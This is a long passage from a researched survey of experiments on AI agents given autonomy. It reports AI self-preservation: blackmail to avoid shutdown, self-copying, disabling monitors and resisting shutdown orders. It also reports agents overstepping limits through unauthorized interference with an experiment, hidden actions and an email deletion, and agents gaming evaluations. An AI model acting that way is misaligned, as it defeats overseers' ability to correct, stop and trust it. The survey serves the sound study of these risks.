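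Small changes to the prompt had large effects. With minimal guidance, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average and each agent left about five notes. When the prompt encouraged creativity, each agent left almost ten notes, but populations died out after 108 steps. When the prompt stated only the physical rules, populations lasted nearly as long as with minimal guidance, but agents wrote less than half as much. These averages come from only five runs per version of the prompt.

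### Why the results differ

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved very differently in Szeider's study and the public-service study. In Szeider's runs, it investigated itself for ten cycles. In the public-service study, it typically read each office document once, wrote one summary and stopped, and it produced something in only about a third of its open-ended runs. Szeider's scaffold restarted the model after every response and prompted it to choose what to explore, whereas agents in the public-service study could end a run at any time.

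The researchers also counted different things as activity. Szeider treats pages of philosophical reflection as a main result, but Kozachek and Srivastava would record a run containing only such reflection as having produced nothing. The same behaviour can therefore lead to opposite answers about whether agents are active when left alone.

Model strength probably affects the quality of self-chosen work. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote beginners' exercises, while o3 developed an algorithm over ten cycles, but these agents also had different prompts and tools. Stronger models are not always more active, since one of the smallest models in the public-service study produced the most output.

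The effect of memory varies too. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when their agent recorded each task, action and outcome, which can stop an agent repeating itself. In *TerraLingua*, agents that saw the last 20 steps instead of only the last one wrote fewer notes, and their populations lasted less than half as long, perhaps because the extra text made each decision harder.

A richer setting made little difference on average. The ten models in the public-service study produced something in 16.0% of open-ended runs in the almost empty folder and 18.7% of those among the records, a gap that chance could explain. The effect varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 rising from 11% to 32% and Llama-3.1-8B falling from 49% to 34%.

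Rewording the prompt changed how often a model acted more than it changed the kind of output it produced. When told "Do what you want", Llama produced something in the city-budget folder 53% of the time. Two rephrasings raised that rate to between 80% and 100%, but its files stayed generic. A test with a single prompt may therefore identify a model's usual kind of output but misstate how often the model produces it.

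Critics worry most about giving one of the strongest current systems broad access and a long time to pursue its own goals, and none of the four studies tested this. The agents' harmless choices are reassuring only about settings where they had little to gain from causing harm.

### Goals that conflict with replacement

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran experiments that deliberately gave agents something to gain. They placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated business, each with an ordinary assignment and access to invented company emails. In one scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

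Anthropic's researchers called this agentic misalignment, meaning that an agent chooses a harmful act when it would otherwise fail at its goal. Chin reports that most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed less harmful options. Explicitly telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The researchers stressed that the scenarios were artificial and that they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

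Rates varied by model and scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rate of 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 across three such tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Apollo Research's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 produced much lower rates. According to Chin, the model received a strongly worded goal and then found messages saying that another system would soon replace it. It tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests, and in about 5% it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring system in less than 1% of tests.

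These results support a limited version of the argument about instrumental goals. A harmless assigned goal can lead to harmful actions, and a model can treat its own replacement as an obstacle even though nobody told it to survive. The tests don't show that self-chosen goals are more dangerous than assigned ones, because people assigned the goals in every case.

### Orders to shut down

In 2025, the AI safety organization Palisade Research tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer more problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

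Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else, its rate also fell to 2%.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported the company's suggestion that models may be developing a "survival drive". Chin mentions that models resisted more when told they would never run again, which fits this explanation. Thorstad describes evidence against it from researchers at Google DeepMind, who tested three leading models. The models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system, although a model trying to survive should have resisted that most.

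A simpler explanation is that the models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and many prioritized the first. This would still be a safety problem, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the clearest wording. But developers could address much of it with better instructions and training.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more recent models comply with shutdown requests across a wider range of work. They took records of agents repairing software, doing other computer tasks and helping real developers, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and had seven models continue from there. Agents could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time in the software repairs, 3.6% in the other computer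 tasks and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

The table shows the results for the computer tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid fake stop requests in files or query results that the agent read. The agent was not supposed to stop in response to these requests.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
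|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance may therefore be sensible caution. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify, but it complied whenever a signature was available and almost never accepted a fake one. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very obedient in the first two columns, but anyone who could give it text to read could usually stop it.

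In the developers' sessions, 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so caution doesn't explain all of them. Kimi, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. When told that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop at once, it wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly. These stated reasons concern unfinished work more than survival, though they may not be what caused the behaviour.

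### What later models did

Anthropic's later Claude models never or almost never blackmail in the original scenario. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why the earlier ones had misbehaved and concluded that safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of an agent using tools. In their account, the model responded to an unfamiliar situation by falling back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes much science fiction. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. Misbehaviour increased when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

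Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well cut the average rate across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people facing dilemmas of their own.

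This work also showed that the test is a flawed measure of safety, because a developer can improve a model's score without improving its conduct elsewhere to the same degree. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

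New scenarios did uncover other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent at a fictional AI company objects to an experiment on ethical grounds and the project leader overrules it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action once, and the other ten models never did.

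Open disobedience was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, but both told the team. In another invented case, GPT-5.5 warned investors about a founder's apparent fraud after the founder had told it to stop taking actions. Although some people would approve of that warning, these agents relied on their own moral judgement, which might be wrong, to override a human decision.

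Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper by researchers at two University of California campuses, who gave seven AI models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven disobeyed their instructions in order to protect it, including by deceiving the user. Nobody had threatened the seven models themselves, so ordinary self-preservation cannot explain the result. They may have acted out of loyalty to another machine, or they may have imitated stories in which characters rescue one another.

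### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

A critic can say the researchers wrote a story with only one dramatic ending and then reported that the models reached it. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, the model learned a convenient secret just as it faced imminent shutdown, and the researchers had removed the milder options. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude continued a familiar kind of story, which supports this criticism.

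An agent that is acting out a story can still do real damage if it has access to real email. Lynch and colleagues cite an incident outside the laboratory in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Engineers also routinely run deliberately harsh tests to learn how a product fails before customers find out. But a harsh test can reveal a weakness without showing how often it would appear under ordinary conditions.

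Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) responded to the criticism by writing 35 less theatrical scenarios, set in seven industries, for *AM-Bench*. While working through its usual emails and tasks, an agent comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, change its goal or take away its tools, and an opportunity for misconduct, such as deception or sabotage. It is under no deadline pressure. The researchers collected 875 responses from each of ten models, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of responses with misconduct for six of the models.

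| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Misconduct therefore does not require an elaborate plot, and it does not always require a threat. Opportunity alone was enough for GPT-5.4 mini and nearly enough for Grok 4.20, so a wish to avoid replacement cannot fully explain the misconduct. The near-zero rates in the last column are consistent with the no-task studies, where most agents faced no threat and had little opportunity.

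A model that recognizes a test may hold back, as in tests of capability, or it may misbehave because nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude blackmailed much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, which suggests that recognizing the test made blackmail less likely. In the 2026 sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but the rates are too similar and the groups too small to show an effect. A model might also suspect a test without mentioning it in writing.

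Biyani and colleagues built some of their tests from real developers' conversations to make them harder to recognize as tests. Outside judges found these significantly less recognizable than the tests made from benchmarks, though this is only indirect evidence about what the models recognized. The models' non-compliance rate on the conversation-based tests was 1.4%, between the rates for the two benchmarks, so the more natural setting did not reveal much hidden resistance.

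Thorstad's objection would apply even if a scenario were perfectly realistic. Palisade's models faced a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction came from Grok 4. This resistance is weak evidence that a future system would refuse to stop when continuing would cause a catastrophe. The later shutdown tests cover many more tasks and models, but they also involve routine work where nothing indicates that continuing would hurt anyone.

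### From test results to rates in the world

A controlled experiment can show how a particular model tends to act with a given prompt, goal and set of tools. Researchers can also find out what the behaviour depends on by changing one condition at a time, as they did when they removed the threats and opportunities. The result may not apply when several conditions change together. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed misconduct in 62% of the office scenarios with both a threat and an opportunity, but failed to comply with only 1% of signed stop requests in the computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in 0.2% of the same office scenarios, but openly interfered with the disputed experiment in 11 of 20 runs.

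To estimate how often something happens in real use, people need a second number:

incidents = number of tasks × share of tasks with the risky conditions × rate of misconduct under those conditions

If a model misbehaves 60% of the time under certain conditions, and one real task in 100,000 has those conditions, a million tasks would produce about six incidents. If one in 1,000 has them, there would be about 600. The experiments estimate rates like the 60%, but not how often the conditions occur in real tasks. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would make models fail and adjusted them against particular models, so their rates describe the bad cases they found.

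Low observed rates are also uncertain. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no failures in 875 runs, the limit falls to about 0.4%, which would still mean up to 4,000 failures in a million similar tasks. Grading errors become important at rates this low. An AI model graded the 35 office scenarios, and it agreed substantially with a human expert but sometimes misclassified neutral phrases as malicious. Some of the misconduct recorded when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity may be such errors.

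## Experiments on whether freedom brings out new abilities

Supporters of greater freedom expect an agent that chooses its own activities to show or develop abilities that assigned tasks would miss. Experiments can test this only if they separate the effects of freedom from those of other changes that often accompany it, such as more time and a memory that lasts between sessions. Many agents described as free are still working towards a score that people chose.

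### Thirty hours on a simulated island

The most direct test comes from MIT. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a commercial coding agent a body on a simulated island and left it there for thirty hours without an objective. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is the Spire. The agent reads a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. New cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough, a secret the researchers added for the agent to find.

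Every hour, software reset the island and cleared the agent's session. Only a folder survived, containing a log of past events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent had written. Each session opened with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic reply told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The researchers ran thirteen copies of the agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all from the same starting point.

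The agents climbed, stacked cubes into towers, laid out patterns on the ground and invented their own versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. One spelled its name in cubes and built a heart in memory of the ring it had lost in the ocean. Another spent most of its thirty hours drawing with the cubes. At the start of a session it would check its list of earlier figures and choose something new, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

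Some agents also ran experiments. One noticed that a cube it threw in mid-jump went unusually high, and guessed that the cube kept the speed of the jump. If so, a cube thrown on the way down should rise less than usual, and it did when the agent tried it. Another agent recorded fifty cycles of juggling, then noticed they had taken only 2.4 seconds, far too short for real catches. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

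### What the islanders had learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the thirteen agents four tasks, with an hour for each. Thirteen new agents with the same model but empty memory files attempted the same tasks.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
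| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent managed more than 4 blocks |

The experienced agents did better on three of the four tasks. The groups were small, but a gap as wide as eight agents against two would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

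Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the memory files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by erasing one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' files and running the original and edited versions five times on every task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same.

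The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this false belief, the agent built taller columns. The agent that spent its time drawing had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its later self not to waste time on it. It never got onto a platform in its thirty hours or in the tests. An assigned climbing task early on might have exposed the error, but the agent was free to avoid climbing.

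In the throwing task, a block thrown straight up from the ground at full speed falls short of the Spire's top. Six agents had found during their free time that a block thrown in mid-jump goes far higher. This surprised Cloos and colleagues, who had not known that their simulator allowed it. An AI coding tool had added the rule without being asked while writing the simulator's code. When the researchers erased the technique from one agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

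This supports the discovery version of the argument for freedom, which is that a free system reveals something nobody thought to test. The designers could also have found the rule by reading their own code, but that is not possible in most real-world settings.

### Freedom, time or memory

The main agents started with a file that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning new things. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents still received the automatic replies and instructions in their memory files to record useful techniques. The researchers gave the four tasks only to agents that had started with the curiosity file, so the comparison doesn't show whether the others learned as much.

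The choice of model made a larger difference, and freedom brought out much less in some capable models than in others. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, all with the curiosity file, tried far fewer kinds of activity than the Claude agents and spent more of their time editing their files or resting. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower.

A bigger problem is that the experienced agents had thirty more hours on the island and files full of notes, as well as freedom. Cloos and colleagues did not test agents that had spent thirty hours on tasks set by people, which could have separated the effect of freedom from that of practice. The experienced agents put an average of 6.8 more objects on the Spire than the inexperienced ones. If agents given set tasks had then averaged eight objects, practice with memory would account for 4.5 of that difference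 and freedom for 2.3. If they had averaged 12, freedom would have been a disadvantage.

One of the inexperienced agents made the same discovery after being assigned a task. Told to build as many five-block towers as possible, it built two with ten of the twelve cubes and concluded that it had finished. It then looked around the island, noticed an extra block near the rock and worked out that throwing the rock made more. With the extra blocks, it completed at least five towers. The agent found the technique while exploring after it thought its task was done, so an agent with both an assigned goal and some freedom can make this kind of discovery.

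The experiment is good evidence that an agent can teach itself useful skills without an assigned task, and that written notes carry those skills forward. But it only weakly supports the claim that the agent learned more by choosing its own goals than it would have by practicing assigned tasks.

As a side effect of free exploration, some agents in early runs without a sandbox read the source code that defined the island, and others came across parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out from nearby folders that they were in an experiment. The researchers then restricted each agent to its own files and its island.

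### Agents that choose what to investigate

Research is a harder test of self-direction because an agent has to judge which questions are worth pursuing. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies this in Station, a simulated research community. Six agents, running on models from three companies, choose their own research topics, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read.

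Du and Chung selected three papers that a leading AI conference had chosen for talks. They gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental materials but hid its results and switched off internet access. Before the runs, they had split each paper's results into about ten findings. A finding counted as rediscovered if the agent's final report made a substantively similar claim and supported it with evidence. An AI model graded the reports. A human expert graded some of them without seeing the model's marks and largely agreed with it.

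The experiment compared Station with two centrally controlled systems. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a main agent assigns tasks to other agents, while AI Scientist-v2 directs experiments through a single search. All the systems were given the same questions and about the same total experiment time. The table shows the share of findings each system recovered.

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, across three models |
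|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| How do networks with a short-term memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0% to 11.1% |
| **Average** | **62.7%** | **15.4%** | **14.4% to 20.6%** |

Some of this research might have been in the models' training data, since one of the papers appeared at a 2025 conference. But the other systems used the same models and recovered far less, so exposure to the papers can't explain Station's lead.

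Another result in the study complicates the table's apparent support for letting agents choose their own directions. Station's agents worked under two constraints. Each had to submit a research proposal to a supervising agent and stick to it for a fixed period, with permission to change course only in exceptional cases. Every 50 turns, each also had to stop and consider whether a human researcher would find its work important. When Du and Chung removed both constraints, the share of findings recovered on the first question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The freer agents changed direction sooner and built less on what they had already found.

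Even the freer version did much better on that question than the centrally controlled systems. Independent choice may have helped, but Station also combined several models and gave the agents a shared library. Du and Chung do not determine how much each part contributed.

Agents also did worst on the question that left them the most to decide. For the first two questions, they received a trained model to study. For the third, they had to train the networks themselves and decide what to look for. They often shifted to improving the networks' memory scores, where they could measure their progress, and neglected to explain how the networks forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

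The scoring is itself biased because it rewards agents only for finding what the human researchers had found. To see whether the agents' other ideas had value, Du and Chung asked an author of the first paper to rate 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

In two further tests without a paper to rediscover, the agents did find something new. One test was on subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through training data that looks unrelated, such as strings of numbers. The agents found that the transfer failed when the trainable add-on to the second model was very large, and that attaching the add-on only to the model's early layers restored it. To Du and Chung's knowledge, nobody had reported this fix.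 Humans chose the topic and suggested general directions, while the agents chose the experiments and asked why the transfer failed.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder task: writing a complete paper good enough for a top conference. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so no model could have seen the answers, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has changed in character.

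For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and open access to the web. The reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. They criticized poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' early approaches, but they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results disappointed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables rejected six approaches within its first fourteen hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could work, and did not change course in the remaining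 110 hours.

Feedback did little to correct this. An AI reviewer built into the system raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers and never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. Both had enough model budget to do so, since they finished with more than half of it unspent.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers with almost no help. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look stronger.

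The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the model or scaffold had caused the failure, they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, much of it on switching between hypotheses, and again produced a paper without a new contribution.

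The two studies' findings are more similar than their headline results suggest. In both, agents left to manage their own time gave up on difficult ideas too soon. Station's commitment rule partly corrected this, which suggests that some limits on an agent's freedom can bring out more of its ability. But the rule would not have helped the agents in the second study abandon a weak approach they had settled on.

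### When people set the problem

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Because the coding agent is always the same, differences in the results reflect the choice of experiments more than programming skill.

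Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks. Their measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a result that took an expert 40. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

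The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Recent models reach good results much faster, but the results are improving more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but they measure only the last two. They also chose tasks that give quick, clear feedback. Opus 5.5 was free to choose its actions and intermediate steps but not its goal, so its success is evidence for that more limited freedom. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the model Kirgis and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference in results.

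Agents given a fixed score to improve can still produce narrow work. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents twelve hours per run to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4% on average. Almost all the gains came from standard engineering, such as adjusting training settings or making a model larger. When the researchers added scheduled checklists and guidance on generating ideas and managing experiments, Opus's average gain rose to 20.1% and its ideas became more varied. As in Station, agents did better with some human-designed structure.

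Agents gamed the evaluation in five of 12 pilot tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data or by writing the answers directly into the program. Zhong and colleagues then withheld the test data from the agents and had separate agents run and audit the submissions. The auditors found no gaming in the main experiment.

Much ordinary work has an assigned goal but no automatic score. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades their work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested, including these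 two newer versions, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

In Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar weaknesses, although Epoch's tasks left the models far less to decide. Too much freedom is therefore not the only cause of poor judgement about quality. But freedom makes poor judgement more harmful, because an agent that sets its own direction depends on that judgement throughout.

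### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents can change themselves as well as choose their actions. The idea dates back to at least 2003, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Useful changes to complex software are very hard to prove correct in advance, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine until capable language models arrived.

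The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaced proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent and repeats a loop:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have the parent propose a change to its own code, such as a better tool for editing files, and write the new version.
3. Check that the new agent runs and can still edit code.
4. Score it on a set of programming problems.
5. Add it to the archive if it works, so that later agents can descend from it.

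The archive keeps low-scoring versions as well as the current best, because one of them may contain a tool that a later version needs.

In the original experiments, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by today's standards, but the increases showed that an agent could make large improvements to its own design.

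The agent had no freedom over its goal. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the system chose which agents to keep by their scores on the two benchmarks. The agent also could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the underlying language models stayed frozen, so the agents rewrote only the scaffold around them. The gain is therefore a form of elicitation. It is evidence for giving agents control over their own tools while using a score set by humans to select the results.

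Later systems extended this control. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by an agent's whole line of descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be a good parent if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent builds and changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, rather than in a separate period of self-improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, a single agent that edits its entire codebase.

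*Hyperagents* (2026) goes furthest in one respect, because its agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure by hand for coding, which limited how well the system could improve at anything else. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the newer approach has brought gains in several domains.

*Hyperagents* also includes comparisons that earlier work on free agents often lacked. In one version, the agent that modifies the others stays fixed. If the full system beats this version, the advantage comes from letting agents improve how they make improvements, not just from more rounds of search. Another version has no archive, which isolates the value of keeping many lines of development open.

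A self-modifying agent also relies heavily on its score being accurate. An agent that games a test in a single run, as in Zhong and colleagues' pilot, produces one misleading result. But in a system that selects its own successors by score, an agent with a change that exploits a flaw in the test could enter the archive and pass that change to all its descendants.

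## What is observed when agents run in ordinary use

In ordinary use, the person running an agent decides how much freedom it gets, often by changing a setting or skipping an approval, whereas in an experiment researchers decide. Records of ordinary use therefore show how much autonomy people grant and what agents do with real email, files and accounts.

### How much autonomy people grant

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some took place in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Others came from agents that other companies built on Claude models, where Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, such as running code or sending a message.

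Claude Code typically worked unattended for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The run length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was gradual and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements also contributed to it.

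Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every step.

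This is some reassurance that experienced users keep paying attention. But users can interrupt only for problems they notice, and the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experience was also not randomly assigned, so people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, or may give it harder tasks that need more correction.

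Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. They may be able to finish more work on their own, but these figures don't measure how much damage an agent would do when it failed.

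Among the other companies' agents, about 80% of tool calls appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a human, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, or about 8,000 of the nearly one million calls sampled. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on very simple ones (87%). Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified a human who was not there, so the true level of oversight is probably lower. Some of the riskiest actions may have been tests, which Anthropic could not reliably distinguish from real use.

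Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result and restore an earlier version. The figures cover one company's models, and that company chose what to measure and publish. Users normally supplied the task, so the figures mostly describe agents' freedom to choose actions and intermediate steps.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw leaves more decisions to the agent. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes it as an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and acts proactively. It first appeared in November 2025, and owners can connect it to their email, files and online accounts. UN University's *the lobster in the machine* explains that such an agent follows standing instructions without waiting for someone to prompt it. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that "claw" is becoming the general name for agents that run on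 personal hardware, take instructions through messaging apps and schedule their own tasks.

Much of an agent's lasting behaviour depends on ordinary text files. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes memory files, which carry information from one session to the next, and configuration files such as SOUL.md, which set out the agent's identity, values and limits. Some agents can edit these files themselves. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a website that the agents apparently built themselves, describes the approach as "give an agent a workspace and see what it builds".

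In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, reported on X that OpenClaw had deleted her email. In her posts, which Willison reproduced, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses an agent's earlier history to make room for new text. By her account, the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction.

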